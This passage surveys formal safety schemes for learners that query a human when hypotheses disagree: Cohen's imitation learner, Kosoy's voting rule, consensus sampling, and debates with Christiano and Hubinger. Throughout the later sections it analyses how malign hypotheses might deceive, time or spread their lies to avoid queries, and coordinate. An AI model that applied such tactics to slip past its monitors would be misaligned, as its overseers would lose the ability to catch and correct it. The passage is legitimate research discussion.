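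The first two theorems quickly imply that the learner's own choices come to match the demonstrator's. On such runs, the learner's own probability for each action is at most the demonstrator's, so the total difference is the leftover probability θ. Without Theorem 1, the result would be trivial, because a learner that always asked would copy the demonstrator perfectly.

**Theorem 4** compares whole histories. The Kullback–Leibler divergence measures how much evidence an observer would gather, on average, that the learner and not the demonstrator had been acting. Over the first *t* steps, again given that the true model stays in the top set,

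divergence ≤ *s*^(1/3) *t*^(2/3) / (1 − α/*w*)² − ln(1 − α/*w*)

The total can grow without limit, but more slowly than the number of steps, so the average per step tends to zero. The measure is especially sensitive to histories that the learner would produce and the demonstrator would not, and these are the histories that matter for safety.

**Theorem 5** is the main safety result. Choose any bad event that can happen within *t* steps, and let *p* be its probability if the demonstrator acted throughout. Write *x* for *t*²*s*. The probability that the event happens under the learner while the true model stays in the top set is at most

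*x* / [ln(*x*/27*p*) − 3 ln ln(1 + *x*^(1/3) / (3*p*^(1/3)))]³

This limit approaches zero as *p* does, so an event that is unlikely enough under the demonstrator is also unlikely under the learner. Theorems 4 and 5 also require fairness, meaning that the world and the demonstrator react to an action in the same way regardless of who chose it.

Cohen and colleagues wanted a guarantee about unlikely events because earlier results assumed a limit on how bad any single outcome could be. They argue that people tolerate outcomes with a 10% chance but keep the chance of devastating ones well below 1%. A rise in an event's probability from 1% to 2% is therefore much less worrying than a rise from one in a billion to 1%. A guarantee about average performance could treat the two changes as equal.

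The limit on the event's probability is hard to prove because the (1 + θ) factors multiply. If the learner asks with probabilities of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 on three successive steps, a history can become up to 1.8 × 1.1 × 1.1, or about 2.2, times as likely as under the demonstrator. Theorem 1 limits the queries only on average, and a rare bad event may consist of runs in which the learner asks far more than usual. The proof has to allow for such runs, which is why the final limit falls so slowly as *p* shrinks.

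### A travel agent with demanding clients

Cohen and colleagues ran the algorithm on a small invented problem. The demonstrator works for an expensive travel agency and has three clients. When a client wants a restaurant, the demonstrator decides whether it should have vegetarian options, a Michelin star, unfamiliar local dishes and a photogenic interior. For each client and feature, she says yes with a fixed probability of one third, two thirds or 1. She chooses by intuition and could not write the probabilities down.

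Twelve probabilities with three possible values each give 3¹², or 531,441, demonstrator models. At each step, the first client asks for a recommendation with probability 1/4, and the other two each ask with probability 1/16. Nobody asks on the remaining steps, and every model then predicts that the demonstrator does nothing.

Each client has a preferred set of four probabilities, which the demonstrator always gets right, and quits once some other set explains the recommendations more than 100 times better. For example, a client who always insists on a Michelin star quits after being recommended a single restaurant without one.

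The learner ran for 32,768 steps with α set to 10⁻¹⁴. Over 20 random seeds, it queried the demonstrator about 487 times per run, with a spread of about 53, and no client ever quit. Clients make a request on three steps in eight, or about 12,288 times per run, so the demonstrator handled about 4% of requests.

With such a small α, the learner was extremely cautious about individual recommendations. At step 1,000 of one run, the leading model gave a 22% chance that the second client should get a restaurant with a star and a photogenic interior but neither of the other features. Another model gave only an 11% chance. It had about a four-millionth of the leader's weight but was still in the top set, so the learner used its estimate.

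The experiment also shows how loose the theorems' bounds are. If all 531,441 models start with equal weight, the chance that the true one ever leaves the top set is at most about five in a billion. There are 17 possible actions (16 combinations of features, plus doing nothing), so Theorem 1 limits the sum of cubed query probabilities to about 2 × 10⁵⁰. But over a run of 32,768 steps, that sum can't exceed 32,768 even if the learner asks every time.

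But this was an easy test of whether the method can stop malign hypotheses, because no wrong model agreed with the demonstrator for 30,000 steps and then recommended a disastrous restaurant. Each one differed from her in the same way throughout the run, so queries kept producing evidence against it.

A different experiment, published by Bengio and colleagues in 2024, shows the effect of α more directly. An agent chose among ten slot machines, and any reward above a threshold caused an explosion that ended the game. A guardrail blocked a choice if any model in the top set assigned too high a probability to an explosion. The guardrail rarely blocked anything when α was close to 1, and the agent often caused an explosion, while an α close to 0 blocked almost every choice, so the agent avoided explosions but earned little.

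### Theorem 5 with numbers

Suppose there are two actions, the true model has a prior weight of 0.1, α is 0.001 and the run lasts 100 steps. A prior weight of 0.1 is generous, since a list of all computable models would give any realistic model of a human far less. These values give

*s* = 2 × 10⁹ × (240 + 12) = 5.04 × 10¹¹

and *t*²*s* = 5.04 × 10¹⁵. The cube root of that number is about 171,452. The limit in Theorem 5 therefore falls below 1 only when the expression in the square brackets exceeds 171,452, and this happens when the demonstrator's probability *p* is below about e^(−171,452), or 10^(−74,461). For any likelier event, the theorem allows the learner to cause it with certainty. To bring the limit down to 1%, *p* would have to be below about e^(−796,000).

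A probability of 10^(−74,461) is far lower than that of any real event. A person who chose between two actions by tossing a fair coin would produce any particular sequence of 100 choices with a probability of about 10^(−30). To reach 10^(−74,461) in 100 steps, the demonstrator would have to give the bad action a probability of about 10^(−745) at every step.

A simpler argument gives a far better limit here. The query probability can't exceed 1, so each step can at most double the probability of a history relative to the demonstrator. Over 100 steps, this factor is at most 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰. An event with probability 10⁻⁴⁰ under the demonstrator would have probability at most about 10⁻¹⁰ under the learner, while Theorem 5 gives no protection against it.

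| Quantity over 100 steps | Limit from the theorem | Limit from simple counting |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of cubed query probabilities (Theorem 1) | 504 billion | 100 |
| Kullback–Leibler divergence in nats (Theorem 4) | about 175,000 | about 69 |
| Demonstrator's probability needed for any protection (Theorem 5) | below 10^(−74,461) | below about 10^(−30) |

The theorems give stronger guarantees than simple counting only on very long runs. Theorem 1 would allow this learner to ask on every step for 504 billion steps, which is about 16,000 years at one action per second. After 10¹⁵ steps, it guarantees that the learner has asked on at most 8% of them on average. After about 1.5 trillion steps, Theorem 5 starts to protect against likelier events than the doubling argument does, but by then both require the event's probability under the demonstrator to be around e^(−10¹²).

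Theorem 2 leaves another gap because, with these values, it allows a 1% chance that the true model leaves the top set at some point, and Theorem 5 does not cover what happens then. The overall bound on the probability of a bad event therefore cannot be lower than 1%. To reduce this bound to one in a million, a developer would have to lower α from 10⁻³ to 10⁻⁷, which would make *s* a trillion times larger because it contains α⁻³.

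The underlying inequality is much more useful than the theorem built on it when a single action would cause the disaster, such as approving a dangerous training method. If the demonstrator would take such an action with a probability of at most one in a billion in any situation that arises, the learner takes it with a probability of at most two in a billion per step while the true model stays in the top set. Over 100 steps, the total probability is at most two in ten million, plus the 1% from Theorem 2. If the demonstrator would never take the action, the total is at most 1%.

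This argument requires a demonstrator who is reliable in every situation the learner might create. It also doesn't cover harm that builds up from many individually ordinary choices, where the factors multiply, which is the kind of case Theorem 5 was meant for. The theorem is important in principle because it shows that a learner that starts out ignorant, never gets a restart and asks less and less often can still keep sufficiently unlikely events unlikely. But it doesn't give developers a usable figure for the risk in a project of realistic length. The practical protection comes from the minimum rule and from choosing α well below the true model's weight, which the developer would have to estimate.

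### Whether the limits can be tightened

The designers consider the size of these numbers a weakness of their results. In *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, they said the bounds could probably be made much tighter and asked for help. Christiano asked whether the learner could keep the probability of a catastrophe within a factor of 1 + ε of the demonstrator's, for some small ε. Cohen thought so but had not proved it. His closest result had a constant of about 40 and also depended on the prior weight of the truth. He was 75% confident that this was due to the method of proof rather than the algorithm.

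Cohen and colleagues are a little more guarded in the journal version. They call the factor of α⁻³ unfortunate, say they found only a roundabout way to prove any limit, and are unsure whether it can be improved. Because α must be smaller than *w*, the factor α⁻³/*w* is always larger than 1/*w*⁴. If the true model's prior weight is a thousand times smaller, the guaranteed limit on queries becomes about a trillion times larger. In this respect the learner is closer to a predictor that follows only its highest-ranked hypothesis than to a full Bayesian mixture, whose error limits grow only with the logarithm of 1/*w*.

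They suggest that the demonstrator could act alone for a while at the start. Each action the demonstrator takes eliminates or weakens many wrong models, and the learner can use the resulting weights as its new prior. If half the models confidently predict one action and half predict another, a single observation nearly doubles the weight of the true model. But this works slowly if each wrong model makes its one mistake at a different time, and it does not help against malign models that agree with the demonstrator for the whole period. The number of queries the learner needs afterward can grow with the malign-to-true ratio.

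Reducing the number of queries would not be enough to make Theorem 5 useful, because its proof treats every query as a possible increase in the probability of the bad event. The travel-agency learner asked only 487 times in 32,768 steps, but even if the proof used that number, the factors from those queries would multiply to at least 2⁴⁸⁷, or more than 10¹⁴⁶. For an event that the demonstrator would cause once in a billion runs, the proof no longer gives a useful bound after about 30 queries. A better theorem would probably have to use the fact that a query usually hands the decision to a person who avoids the bad event.

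Later designs get better limits by asking for something different. Ebtekar and Cohen (2026), in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, describe an agent that pursues rewards and sometimes hands control to a trusted mentor. Its real rewards are always between 0 and 1, but its prior includes the possibility of a huge loss, −*L*. In an unfamiliar situation the agent can't rule that loss out, so its expected reward falls and the mentor takes over. The expected number of these safety interventions is at most

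*L* / (1 − γ) × ln(1/*w*)

where γ, a number below 1, sets how much the agent cares about later rewards and *w* is now the prior weight of the true environment. If *w* falls from one in ten to one in ten billion, this limit only becomes ten times larger. In the imitation learner's Theorem 1, the same change would multiply the limit by about 10³⁶ if α shrank in proportion.

The drawback is that *L* may have to be very large. To guarantee that the agent is never the first to cause a given catastrophe, *L* must be at least a constant times 2 to the power of the catastrophe's description length in bits. A catastrophe that takes 100 bits to describe would need an *L* of around 10³⁰ or more, and the limit on interventions grows in proportion to *L*. The agent also hands over control at random times to learn from its mentors, and nobody can compute its decisions exactly.

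In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) describe an agent that uses no Bayesian weights. It compares its present situation with earlier ones and asks a mentor when none is similar. They prove that both the number of queries and the total shortfall in reward, compared with the mentor, grow more slowly than time, even when some mistakes are irreversible. Over *T* steps, the shortfall grows roughly like *T* to the power (2*n* + 1)/(2*n* + 2), where *n* is the number of dimensions needed to describe a situation. With ten dimensions and a million steps, that is still more than half a million, ignoring constant factors. The agent also needs a measure of similarity that puts dangerous cases far from safe ones, but two training methods could look almost identical by most measures even though only one is dangerous.

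If the imitation learner's list contains only programs that run quickly, the whole procedure is computable in principle, but the list is still far too long to search, and tighter limits would not solve this. Bengio and colleagues point out that approximating the top set is much harder than approximating the posterior, since a model with a tiny share of the weight can determine the minimum. Cohen and colleagues suggested in 2024 that a group of separately trained models might be used in place of the top set. They were reluctant to recommend this where a catastrophe is possible, unless there is a strong argument that the group includes every kind of model that matters.

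## Answering only when hypotheses agree, and what it costs

The imitation learner queries a person whenever the models in its top set disagree, even if the dissenting model has only a tiny share of the weight. A predictor could make fewer queries if it had an upper bound on the total weight of malign hypotheses. It would answer whenever removing all the malign hypotheses, whichever they are, would leave its answer unchanged, and would otherwise query a person. The number of queries would then depend on the malign-to-true ratio, and researchers' guesses about that ratio range from less than 1 to 2¹⁰⁰ or more.

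### Predictors that know when to ask

The idea of answering only when hypotheses agree predates the imitation learner. *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, 2016) retells a parable about a neural network that the US Army trained to distinguish Soviet tanks from American ones. The network did suspiciously well, and researchers found that it had learned to recognise brightness, because all the photographs of Soviet tanks were taken on sunny days and all those of American tanks on cloudy days. A safer system would have detected that its training data contained no American tanks in sunshine, and flagged the first one it encountered for a human to label.

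One method Taylor and colleagues discuss, "knows what it knows" learning, keeps a list of plausible hypotheses and classifies a picture only when all of them agree. The hypotheses "tank type" and "brightness" give different labels to a picture of an American tank in sunshine, so the system asks a person for the correct label, which eliminates one of the two. Under certain conditions, such a learner makes no critical errors and asks only a limited number of times. In 2016, however, they knew of efficient versions only for simple cases, such as short lists of hypotheses.

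Kosoy developed a similar approach for agents that act in the world. *Delegative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* describes an agent that knows neither its environment nor its reward function and can hand any decision to an advisor who knows both. A later version, *Delegative Reinforcement Learning with a Merely Sane Advisor* (Kosoy, 2017), requires less of the advisor. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) then proves limits on how often such an agent asks the advisor and how much reward it loses.

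Her 2019 paper uses an agent with two possible actions to illustrate the problem. One action earns a reward of 1 every time, and the other leads to a trap where the agent never earns anything again. An agent that doesn't know which action leads to the trap can't safely find out by trying them. Kosoy's agent discards hypotheses whose probability falls below a threshold, and takes an action itself only if the advisor might take it under every remaining hypothesis. Since the advisor never enters a trap, the action is safe as long as the true hypothesis hasn't been discarded.

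If the agent plans 10,000 times further ahead, the limit on how often it asks grows only about tenfold. But the limit also grows roughly as the number of hypotheses to the power 1.5, so having 100 times as many hypotheses raises it about a thousandfold. The result covers only finite lists of hypotheses, and the universal prior contains infinitely many.

### A vote with a margin

In 2021 Kosoy sketched a rule that uses the hypotheses' weights, in the discussion under *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*. It covers questions with two possible answers, 0 and 1, and hypotheses that always predict one or the other with certainty. The developer has to supply two numbers:

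- δ, a floor on the prior weight of the true hypothesis
- ε, a ceiling on the combined prior weight of all malign hypotheses

The predictor discards every hypothesis that starts with a weight below δ. For each question, it adds up the prior weights of the hypotheses that have not yet been wrong, with *p*₀ the total for those that predict 0 and *p*₁ the total for those that predict 1. Then it follows three instructions:

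- If *p*₀ > *p*₁ + ε, or if *p*₁ = 0, answer 0.
- If *p*₁ > *p*₀ + ε, or if *p*₀ = 0, answer 1.
- Otherwise, ask the human.

If 0 leads by more than ε, it would still lead without the malign hypotheses, even if all of them predicted 0, because their total weight is at most ε. If one side is empty, all the remaining hypotheses agree, including the true one. The predictor never rescales the weights, so the malign hypotheses' total weight stays at most ε as hypotheses drop out.

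In this invented example, a developer asks yes-or-no questions about what a research team would recommend. The ceiling ε is 0.1 and the floor δ is 0.01.

| Question | Weight for yes | Weight for no | Lead | Result | Weight left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.40 | Answers yes | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.53 | 0.47 | 0.06 | Asks; the team says no | 0.47 |
| 3 | 0.30 | 0.17 | 0.13 | Answers yes | 0.47 |
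| 4 | 0.27 | 0.20 | 0.07 | Asks; the team says yes | 0.27 |
| 5 | 0.17 | 0.10 | 0.07 | Asks; the team says no | 0.10 |
| 6 | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.08 | Asks; the team says no | 0.01 |

By question 6, hypotheses with 90% of the remaining weight predict yes. If they are malign, a majority vote would give a captured prediction. Kosoy's rule sends the question to the team instead. Once the remaining weight is at most ε, neither side can lead by more than ε, so any disagreement leads to a query.

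The predictor can still make ordinary mistakes. On question 1, the true hypothesis might have predicted no and been outvoted by harmless hypotheses that were wrong. Kosoy assumes that a predictor with no malign hypotheses is safe. She finds this plausible but would like a formal justification. She had already noticed a problem with such assumptions, which is that a series of actions can be dangerous even if each comes from a different harmless hypothesis, as with the two separately tolerable choices about status messages. She suggested assuming instead that every dangerous strategy takes many bits to describe, even given a full description of the human.

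### Counting the queries

Let *P* be the total weight left. The predictor asks only when the two sides are within ε of each other, so the larger side has at most (*P* + ε)/2. The human's reply eliminates one side completely. After *n* queries, therefore,

*P* ≤ ε + (1 − ε)/2ⁿ

Each query roughly halves the remaining weight until, after log₂(1/ε) queries, it is at most 2ε. From then on, a query may remove only one hypothesis. But every hypothesis weighs at least δ, so at most 2ε/δ of them are left, and the total number of queries is at most about

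log₂(1/ε) + 2ε/δ

Kosoy gives this as roughly log(1/ε) + ε/δ, without the constant factors. In the invented example, the limit is about 23 queries.

The first term may be large too. If a correct model of a human starts with a weight of about 2 to the power −10¹⁴, as Christiano guessed, log₂(1/ε) could be around 100 trillion. As with the imitation learner, records of the team's past decisions can reduce the first term much of the way in advance, but not the second, because malign hypotheses predict those decisions correctly.

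Christiano had described a case in which no clever rule could avoid that term. The case has 1,000 hypotheses of equal weight, one true and 999 malign, and 1,000 decisions that could each be catastrophic. On 999 of the decisions, a single malign hypothesis makes a false prediction and all the others are correct. On the remaining decision, which the developer can't identify in advance, every malign hypothesis recommends the same catastrophic action and only the true one disagrees.

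In every decision, one hypothesis disagrees with the rest, and the predictor can't tell from the vote whether that hypothesis is malign or the only correct one, so it has to ask about every disagreement. Cohen noted that the replies would eliminate some malign hypotheses, but he agreed that the number of queries grows in proportion to the number of hypotheses.

A majority vote would get 999 of these decisions right without any queries, but its only mistake would be the catastrophe. To prevent that mistake, the developer may have to answer 999 queries. A full mixture's error limit grows only with the logarithm of the number of hypotheses because it allows a few mistakes, but in this case the developer can't allow any.

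The next table shows how the second term grows with the malign hypotheses' lead in bits. The last column assumes someone answers one query a minute without stopping.

| Malign lead | Ratio ε/δ, and rough number of queries | Rough number if the ratio is squared | Time to answer the unsquared number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 bits | 1,000 | 1 million | 17 hours |
| 20 bits | 1 million | 1 trillion | 2 years |
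| 30 bits | 1 billion | 10¹⁸ | 2,000 years |
| 100 bits | 10³⁰ | 10⁶⁰ | 2 × 10²⁴ years |

A minute per query is optimistic for safety research. If each query required a month of the team's work, even a 10-bit lead could use up about 85 years.

The squared column is for humans who don't always make the same choice in the same situation. Christiano accepted Kosoy's count for predictable humans but expected it to grow as ε²/δ² for unpredictable ones, because malign hypotheses could then shift probabilities slightly instead of making a plainly false prediction. He did not derive this figure. In the imitation learner example, a malign model that assigned 60/40 odds to an even choice lost about 0.03 bits per query. At 55/45 it would lose only about 0.007 bits, so exposing the model takes about four times as many queries when the shift is halved.

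Cohen was less sure that the result would carry over to unpredictable humans. As with the imitation learner, the total number of queries could grow without limit even if the query rate kept falling, though he did not know whether that would happen here.

### How large the ratio might be

A disagreement of 20 bits about the ratio changes the number of queries by a factor of a million. Cohen expected malign programs to be longer than the true one because a malign model has to work out the correct answer and also decide when and how to lie. The part that works out the answer could serve as a model by itself, and Cohen thought it must be simpler than the whole.

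Christiano replied that part of a program can be longer than the program that produces it. Suppose the true hypothesis is a detailed simulation of a human. Another program might run a different process that outputs the code for this simulation, and then run that code. He expected this indirect program to be shorter, since simple physics and a long history can produce a human.

*Formal Inner Alignment, Prospectus* (2021) argues that a malign hypothesis has to describe goals and planning, which adds to its length, but that the true hypothesis needs much of the same description if the data come from a world full of people who have goals and make plans. The essay also considers whether a short piece of extra code could turn any hypothesis into a malign one.

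That possibility has little effect on Kosoy's rule if the malign copy needs 20 bits of extra code, because the copy then has about a millionth of the original's weight and is a negligible part of the vote. For the rule to withhold answers often, malign hypotheses would have to produce the correct predictions with less code than the true hypothesis, as they do in Christiano's story about simulators.

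Realistic models are so large that the question is hard to settle by intuition. The 100-bit lead that Christiano considered possible is only 0.00000001% of a trillion-bit model. Christiano thought it would be surprising if the shortest honest and malign models were that close, unless a model's skills were almost completely separate from its values. Cohen had pictured the difference as random noise in the number of bits and had not considered it as a percentage. Given Christiano's argument, anybody should have little confidence that the lead is below 30 bits, but the argument gives no particular reason to expect the malign models to be ahead.

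Cohen also questioned whether a model could be favoured merely because it is malign. Suppose that for any true process, some malign model gets more weight. If that malign model had itself generated the data, a second malign model should outweigh it, a third should outweigh the second, and so on. Christiano answered that the first malign model gains its advantage by replacing a bad prior with a better one, and that there is no reason to expect the same gain a second time.

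Even a large ratio would require few queries if one hypothesis held all the malign weight. Cohen pointed out that a single model with a billion times the weight of the truth takes only one query to stop, because it loses all its weight when the human contradicts it. The number of queries becomes large when there are a billion separate models that each require one.

Christiano thought that a malign program much shorter than the true one would automatically yield many malign programs. If it is 100 bits shorter, adding 100 arbitrary bits to it produces about 2¹⁰⁰ programs of the same length as the true one. Cohen wondered whether this would involve some overhead. It probably would, because copies that ignore the extra bits would all lie on the same question, and one reply would eliminate them together. To force separate queries, each copy would have to use its extra bits to choose a different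 moment to lie, and the agents inside would need some way to read those bits.

### When malign hypotheses would lie

Cohen expected many malign hypotheses to lie at the same few valuable moments because of their incentives. Together they would cause the developer more trouble by spreading their lies out, but no individual hypothesis gains from doing so. A hypothesis that lies early uses up some of the human's time and loses its own weight, and any benefit goes to hypotheses that probably have different goals. Cohen described spread-out lies as a public good that each malign hypothesis would prefer the others to provide.

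Christiano thought they would spread out for selfish reasons, to avoid being caught. If the most important decision has a 99.99% chance of a query and a slightly less important one has a small chance, a competent liar would lie about the less important one.

Cohen compared the liars to firms that compete until none makes a profit. Christiano replied that these firms could sell in many countries, and would not all crowd into the most attractive one once competition had made it a bad place to sell.

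Christiano then turned this into a rough lower limit on the harm. If people will answer a billion queries in total and there are two billion competent malign hypotheses, people can answer queries at only half of the two billion best opportunities to lie. At some of these opportunities, then, the chance of a query is at most 50%, and a competent hypothesis could lie there. The expected harm is therefore at least half of what a successful lie would do at the two-billionth-best opportunity. He acknowledged that the argument was not completely formal.

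Cohen objected that the predictor sends a query whenever a hypothesis with enough weight dissents, rather than choosing its queries in advance. Whoever controls a malign hypothesis and understands this rule therefore knows that a lie would trigger a query. They can give up and settle for slightly shifting the odds between the human's acceptable choices, or they can wait, hoping that others will lie first until the developers grow tired of answering and quietly relax the rule. Cohen compared those who lie first to soldiers in the front line and doubted that any would volunteer.

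Cohen is right about the rule as Kosoy wrote it, which has no limit on the number of queries. Christiano's calculation applies if people eventually stop answering, which seems likely if they face a billion queries. Cohen cared more about the share of questions that lead to a query than about the total. A billion queries in a trillion questions would be only 0.1%, but they could be concentrated on the important questions, where the agents behind malign hypotheses have most reason to make them disagree.

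For a safety project with ten irreversible decisions, the maximum human work is much lower than the table suggests. If malign hypotheses dissent on all ten, as they may, the team has to do the research itself, just as it would have without an oracle. If they don't dissent because they expect to fail, the oracle gives the honest answer. As long as δ and ε are correct and people answer every query, a large ratio makes the oracle less useful but doesn't increase how often it gives dishonest answers.

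The developer also can't tell from Kosoy's count when the queries will come. A malign hypothesis can agree with the true one for an extremely long time before it first differs. *Formal Inner Alignment, Prospectus* puts the best general limit on this delay at the "busy beaver" function of the program's length. This is the longest that any program of that length can run before it stops, and it grows faster than any function a computer can calculate. The developer therefore can't train the predictor in a protected setting until the disagreements end and then dismiss the people who answer its queries.

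### Whether they could cooperate

Evan Hubinger, the first author of *Conditioning Predictive Models*, asked in *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem* why malign hypotheses could not solve their coordination problem. Cohen replied that they have no contact with each other and each gets only one chance. A hypothesis that refuses to cooperate benefits from the others' restraint as much as one that cooperates. Since some would certainly refuse, any that cooperated would be helping those too, and Cohen knew of no decision theory that recommends this.

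Hubinger answered that some hypotheses are built to cooperate, whether or not cooperating is rational. Hypotheses that give false predictions early lose their weight, so those that wait should eventually outlast them. He worried that the ones that wait would match the true model perfectly until they had so much of the weight that the predictor no longer used the true model, and would then all give false predictions at once.

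Cohen replied that if cooperation doesn't develop naturally from simple physics, a program has to specify it, and the extra bits reduce the program's weight. He also compared early liars to people who pick fruit from public trees just before it is ripe. Those who wait may find none left, so hypotheses that wait don't necessarily outlast the others.

His answer to the possibility that all the malign hypotheses lie at once was that, if the threshold is set well below the true model's starting weight, the true model will probably never leave the imitation learner's top set, however long the malign hypotheses wait before lying. Kosoy's rule goes further, because it never drops a correct hypothesis that started above δ. Under her rule, if all the malign hypotheses lie together, they use up only one query, since the human's reply eliminates every one of them. They would do the most harm by agreeing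 to take turns, which requires each hypothesis to accept elimination when its turn comes.

A commenter, Ofer, suggested that malign hypotheses might make this sacrifice if they shared some goals. If a malign hypothesis had a 0.1% chance of success and the developers would otherwise end the experiment, it might prefer that another malign hypothesis, chosen at random, take control. Cohen thought some would reason this way but that most would see little difference. An agent with unusual goals would probably find a world shaped by another agent's unusual goals about as worthless as one shaped by humans.

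Cohen's case against voluntary turn-taking seems stronger than Hubinger's case for it. But Christiano's liars don't need an agreement to spread out their attempts, since each could be looking for a moment when it might succeed.

### Changing the prior to shrink the ratio

If the universal prior gives malign hypotheses too large a lead, a developer could use a different prior. The simulators' main advantage is that the direct hypothesis spends so many bits on its reading rule. Kosoy proposed a prior that gives every hypothesis a large allowance for this rule. One can picture drawing a hypothesis from it in four steps:

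1. Draw a program from the universal prior.
2. Draw a number of states from a distribution with a very high average.
3. Build a finite automaton with that many states and random rules. (A finite automaton is a simple machine that reads one symbol at a time and remembers only which state it is in.)
4. Run the program's output through the automaton, and treat the result as the predicted data.

The program supplies the physics, which may take a lot of computation even if its description is short. The automaton supplies the reading rule, which is easy to compute but may need a long description. In the earlier invented example, the direct hypothesis used 100 bits to locate the sensor, and the simulation hypothesis used 60 for the simulators' channel and for picking the prediction. If the allowance covered all of these, the direct hypothesis would take 200 bits and the simulation hypothesis 210,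 making the simulation hypothesis 10 bits longer instead of 30 bits shorter.

The new prior differs from the universal prior by at most a constant factor. Theorists usually ignore such factors, but Kosoy noted that the simulators' advantage is also only a constant factor.

Christiano had tried something similar and run into trouble with "giant" universes. A very short program can run every possible computation in turn. If reading rules did not lower a hypothesis's weight, the automaton could pick out any of these computations, and the hypothesis would avoid the penalty for describing its physics. Kosoy replied that they do lower it, because a particular automaton with *n* states has to turn up by chance inside a random one with *m* states, which happens with a probability of about *m* to the power −*n*. With 1,000 states and a needed part of only ten, the probability is about 10⁻³⁰. A 10-bit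 program has a weight of about 1/1,000, so moving the description into the automaton would lower the hypothesis's weight far more than keeping it in the program.

Kosoy's answer deals with giant universes but raises a question about the original proposal. The direct hypothesis also needs a particular automaton to find its sensor, and the same calculation seems to penalize it heavily for that. Kosoy hoped to prove, but had not yet proved, that two agents using this prior in the same universe, with roughly the same information, would reach similar conclusions.

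Another change is to penalise programs that run for a long time, since simulating a universe full of civilizations takes far more computation than most predictions. The speed prior, for example, penalises each doubling of a program's running time as much as one extra bit of length. A malign program's 30-bit lead would then disappear if it ran more than a billion times as long as the true program.

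*Formal Inner Alignment, Prospectus* gives reasons to doubt that this excludes malign hypotheses in general. A human brain uses about the same amount of processing for each successive action, so a penalty mild enough to allow useful predictions would also allow an agent about as capable as a human. A malign program could also spread a long calculation over the whole series of predictions. If it needed to crack a password before lying, for example, it could do a little of the work before each honest answer. Some people have argued that time limits could make matters worse, because a program that must use its time well is more likely to work towards a goal.

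Christiano objected to all such repairs because the developer would have to get the prior almost exactly right. The prior has several predictable faults, including its reading rules, its choice of programming language, and its failure to account for the fact that the data reach something that can make predictions. Agents inside a hypothesis could exploit any fault that remained. The developer only needs to reduce the ratio to a manageable size, but Christiano still found the approach frightening.

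Kosoy thinks most faults in a prior would not help an attacker. A prior with an odd bias favours simulators whose own universe fits that bias. Because these simulators evolved there, they would probably share the bias and target other universes that fit it. The bias would then reduce the weights of the malign hypotheses and the true one by similar factors, so their ratio would change little. This is plausible for an arbitrary bias, such as a preference for one programming language. It is less convincing for a fault that intelligent beings would notice and correct, which is the kind the simulators in Christiano's story rely on.

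Christiano preferred to build a predictor that would use the same considerations as its attackers. If simulators realise that important decisions deserve more attention and concentrate on those, the predictor should also give more weight to the possibility that it faces a real decision of that kind. This would remove the simulators' advantage without requiring the developer to foresee it. But neither Christiano nor Kosoy could specify an algorithm that does this.

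### Counting models instead of weighing them

A developer could avoid the ratio altogether by collecting several separately built models and giving each an equal vote, however long its description. Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025), in *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, propose a method of this kind for systems that generate text or images. The developer has *k* models and assumes that at least *s* of them are safe, without knowing which. The algorithm works in rounds:

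1. Pick one of the *k* models at random and let it generate an output.
2. Find the probability that each model gives to that output.
3. Divide the average of the *s* lowest probabilities by the average of all *k*, and accept the output with that probability.
4. If no output has passed after *R* rounds, decline to answer.

Suppose two of three models are safe and would never recommend the exemption for routine status messages, while the third recommends it 99% of the time. The two lowest probabilities for the exemption are both zero, so the algorithm never accepts it. In general, the probability of an unsafe output is at most *R* times the average probability for the *s* safest models. If that average is one in a million and *R* is 100, the limit is one in 10,000. This guarantee holds for any definition of "unsafe", and the developer doesn't have to write the definition down.

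The algorithm's usefulness depends on how far the models' outputs overlap, and Kalai and colleagues warn that even harmless language models may overlap very little. The overlap can shrink quickly as outputs get longer. Suppose a developer has two models, assumes that one is safe, and finds that their probabilities for each next word overlap by 99%. Over 1,000 words, the overlap could fall to 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.004%. The algorithm would then need about 16,000 rounds for an even chance of returning anything, and the limit on risk would rise to 16,000 times the risk of the safer model. Agreement is therefore much easier to get on a short answer than on a twenty-page report, which even two honest teams would almost never write identically.

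A later variant in *Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) declines less often. If every candidate fails the acceptance test, the algorithm tosses a coin to decide whether to decline or return a rejected candidate. To choose that candidate, it takes those that came closest to passing and picks the one with the highest total probability under the models that the test left out, which are the models that favour it most. If one of those models is malign, the algorithm could return the answer that the test was meant to stop.

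## What the guarantees assume about the human and the world

When their hypotheses disagree, the imitation learner and Kosoy's voting rule both query a person. Their proofs assume that the hypotheses include a correct model of this person, and that nothing goes wrong while the system waits for a reply. The proofs also depend on how the rest of the world reacts to the system's decisions. A safety project could violate any of these assumptions without its researchers noticing.

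### A correct model of the human

Realizability is an awkward assumption for a system that predicts the whole world, because a complete model of the world would have to include the computer that runs the model. In *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, Cohen said that imitation avoids this difficulty because "the imitator can just be bigger than the demonstrator". The learner also doesn't have to predict how the world will respond to its actions, since it observes the response. Cohen thought that even a system that had to model the world could in theory avoid the difficulty by modeling only the world outside its computer, on the condition that the computer keeps working as designed.

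Imitation loses some of this advantage when the demonstrator is a research team. The team runs experiments and may consult other AI systems, so a learner that forecasts the team's whole report in one step also has to predict the results of those experiments and consultations. Cohen and colleagues concede that realizability is often infeasible in practice, because any computer model of a person will differ somewhat from the person.

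Suppose the team would exempt routine status messages from monitoring 1% of the time, but every model on the learner's list gives a probability of 20%. Because the models all give the same probability, the learner never queries the team. It exempts the messages 20 times as often as the team would, and it never receives replies that would be evidence against its models. Even if it did query the team, the replies could only shift weight between models that are all wrong.

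Cohen and colleagues think that a close approximation may be good enough. If the best model on the list gives a bad event a low probability, the learner plausibly will too, but they have not proved this. Malign hypotheses could make an approximation much less safe. Suppose the demonstrator chooses between two options with equal probability, and the best honest model puts the odds at 60/40. That model loses about 0.03 bits per reply, so after 1,000 replies it is about 29 bits behind any hypothesis that gets the odds exactly right. If the only such hypothesis is malign, the demonstrator's own replies have given it that lead. A malign hypothesis that predicts this well must contain an accurate model of the demonstrator, which may also be on the list by itself. But this helps only if that model starts with enough weight for the learner to consider it.

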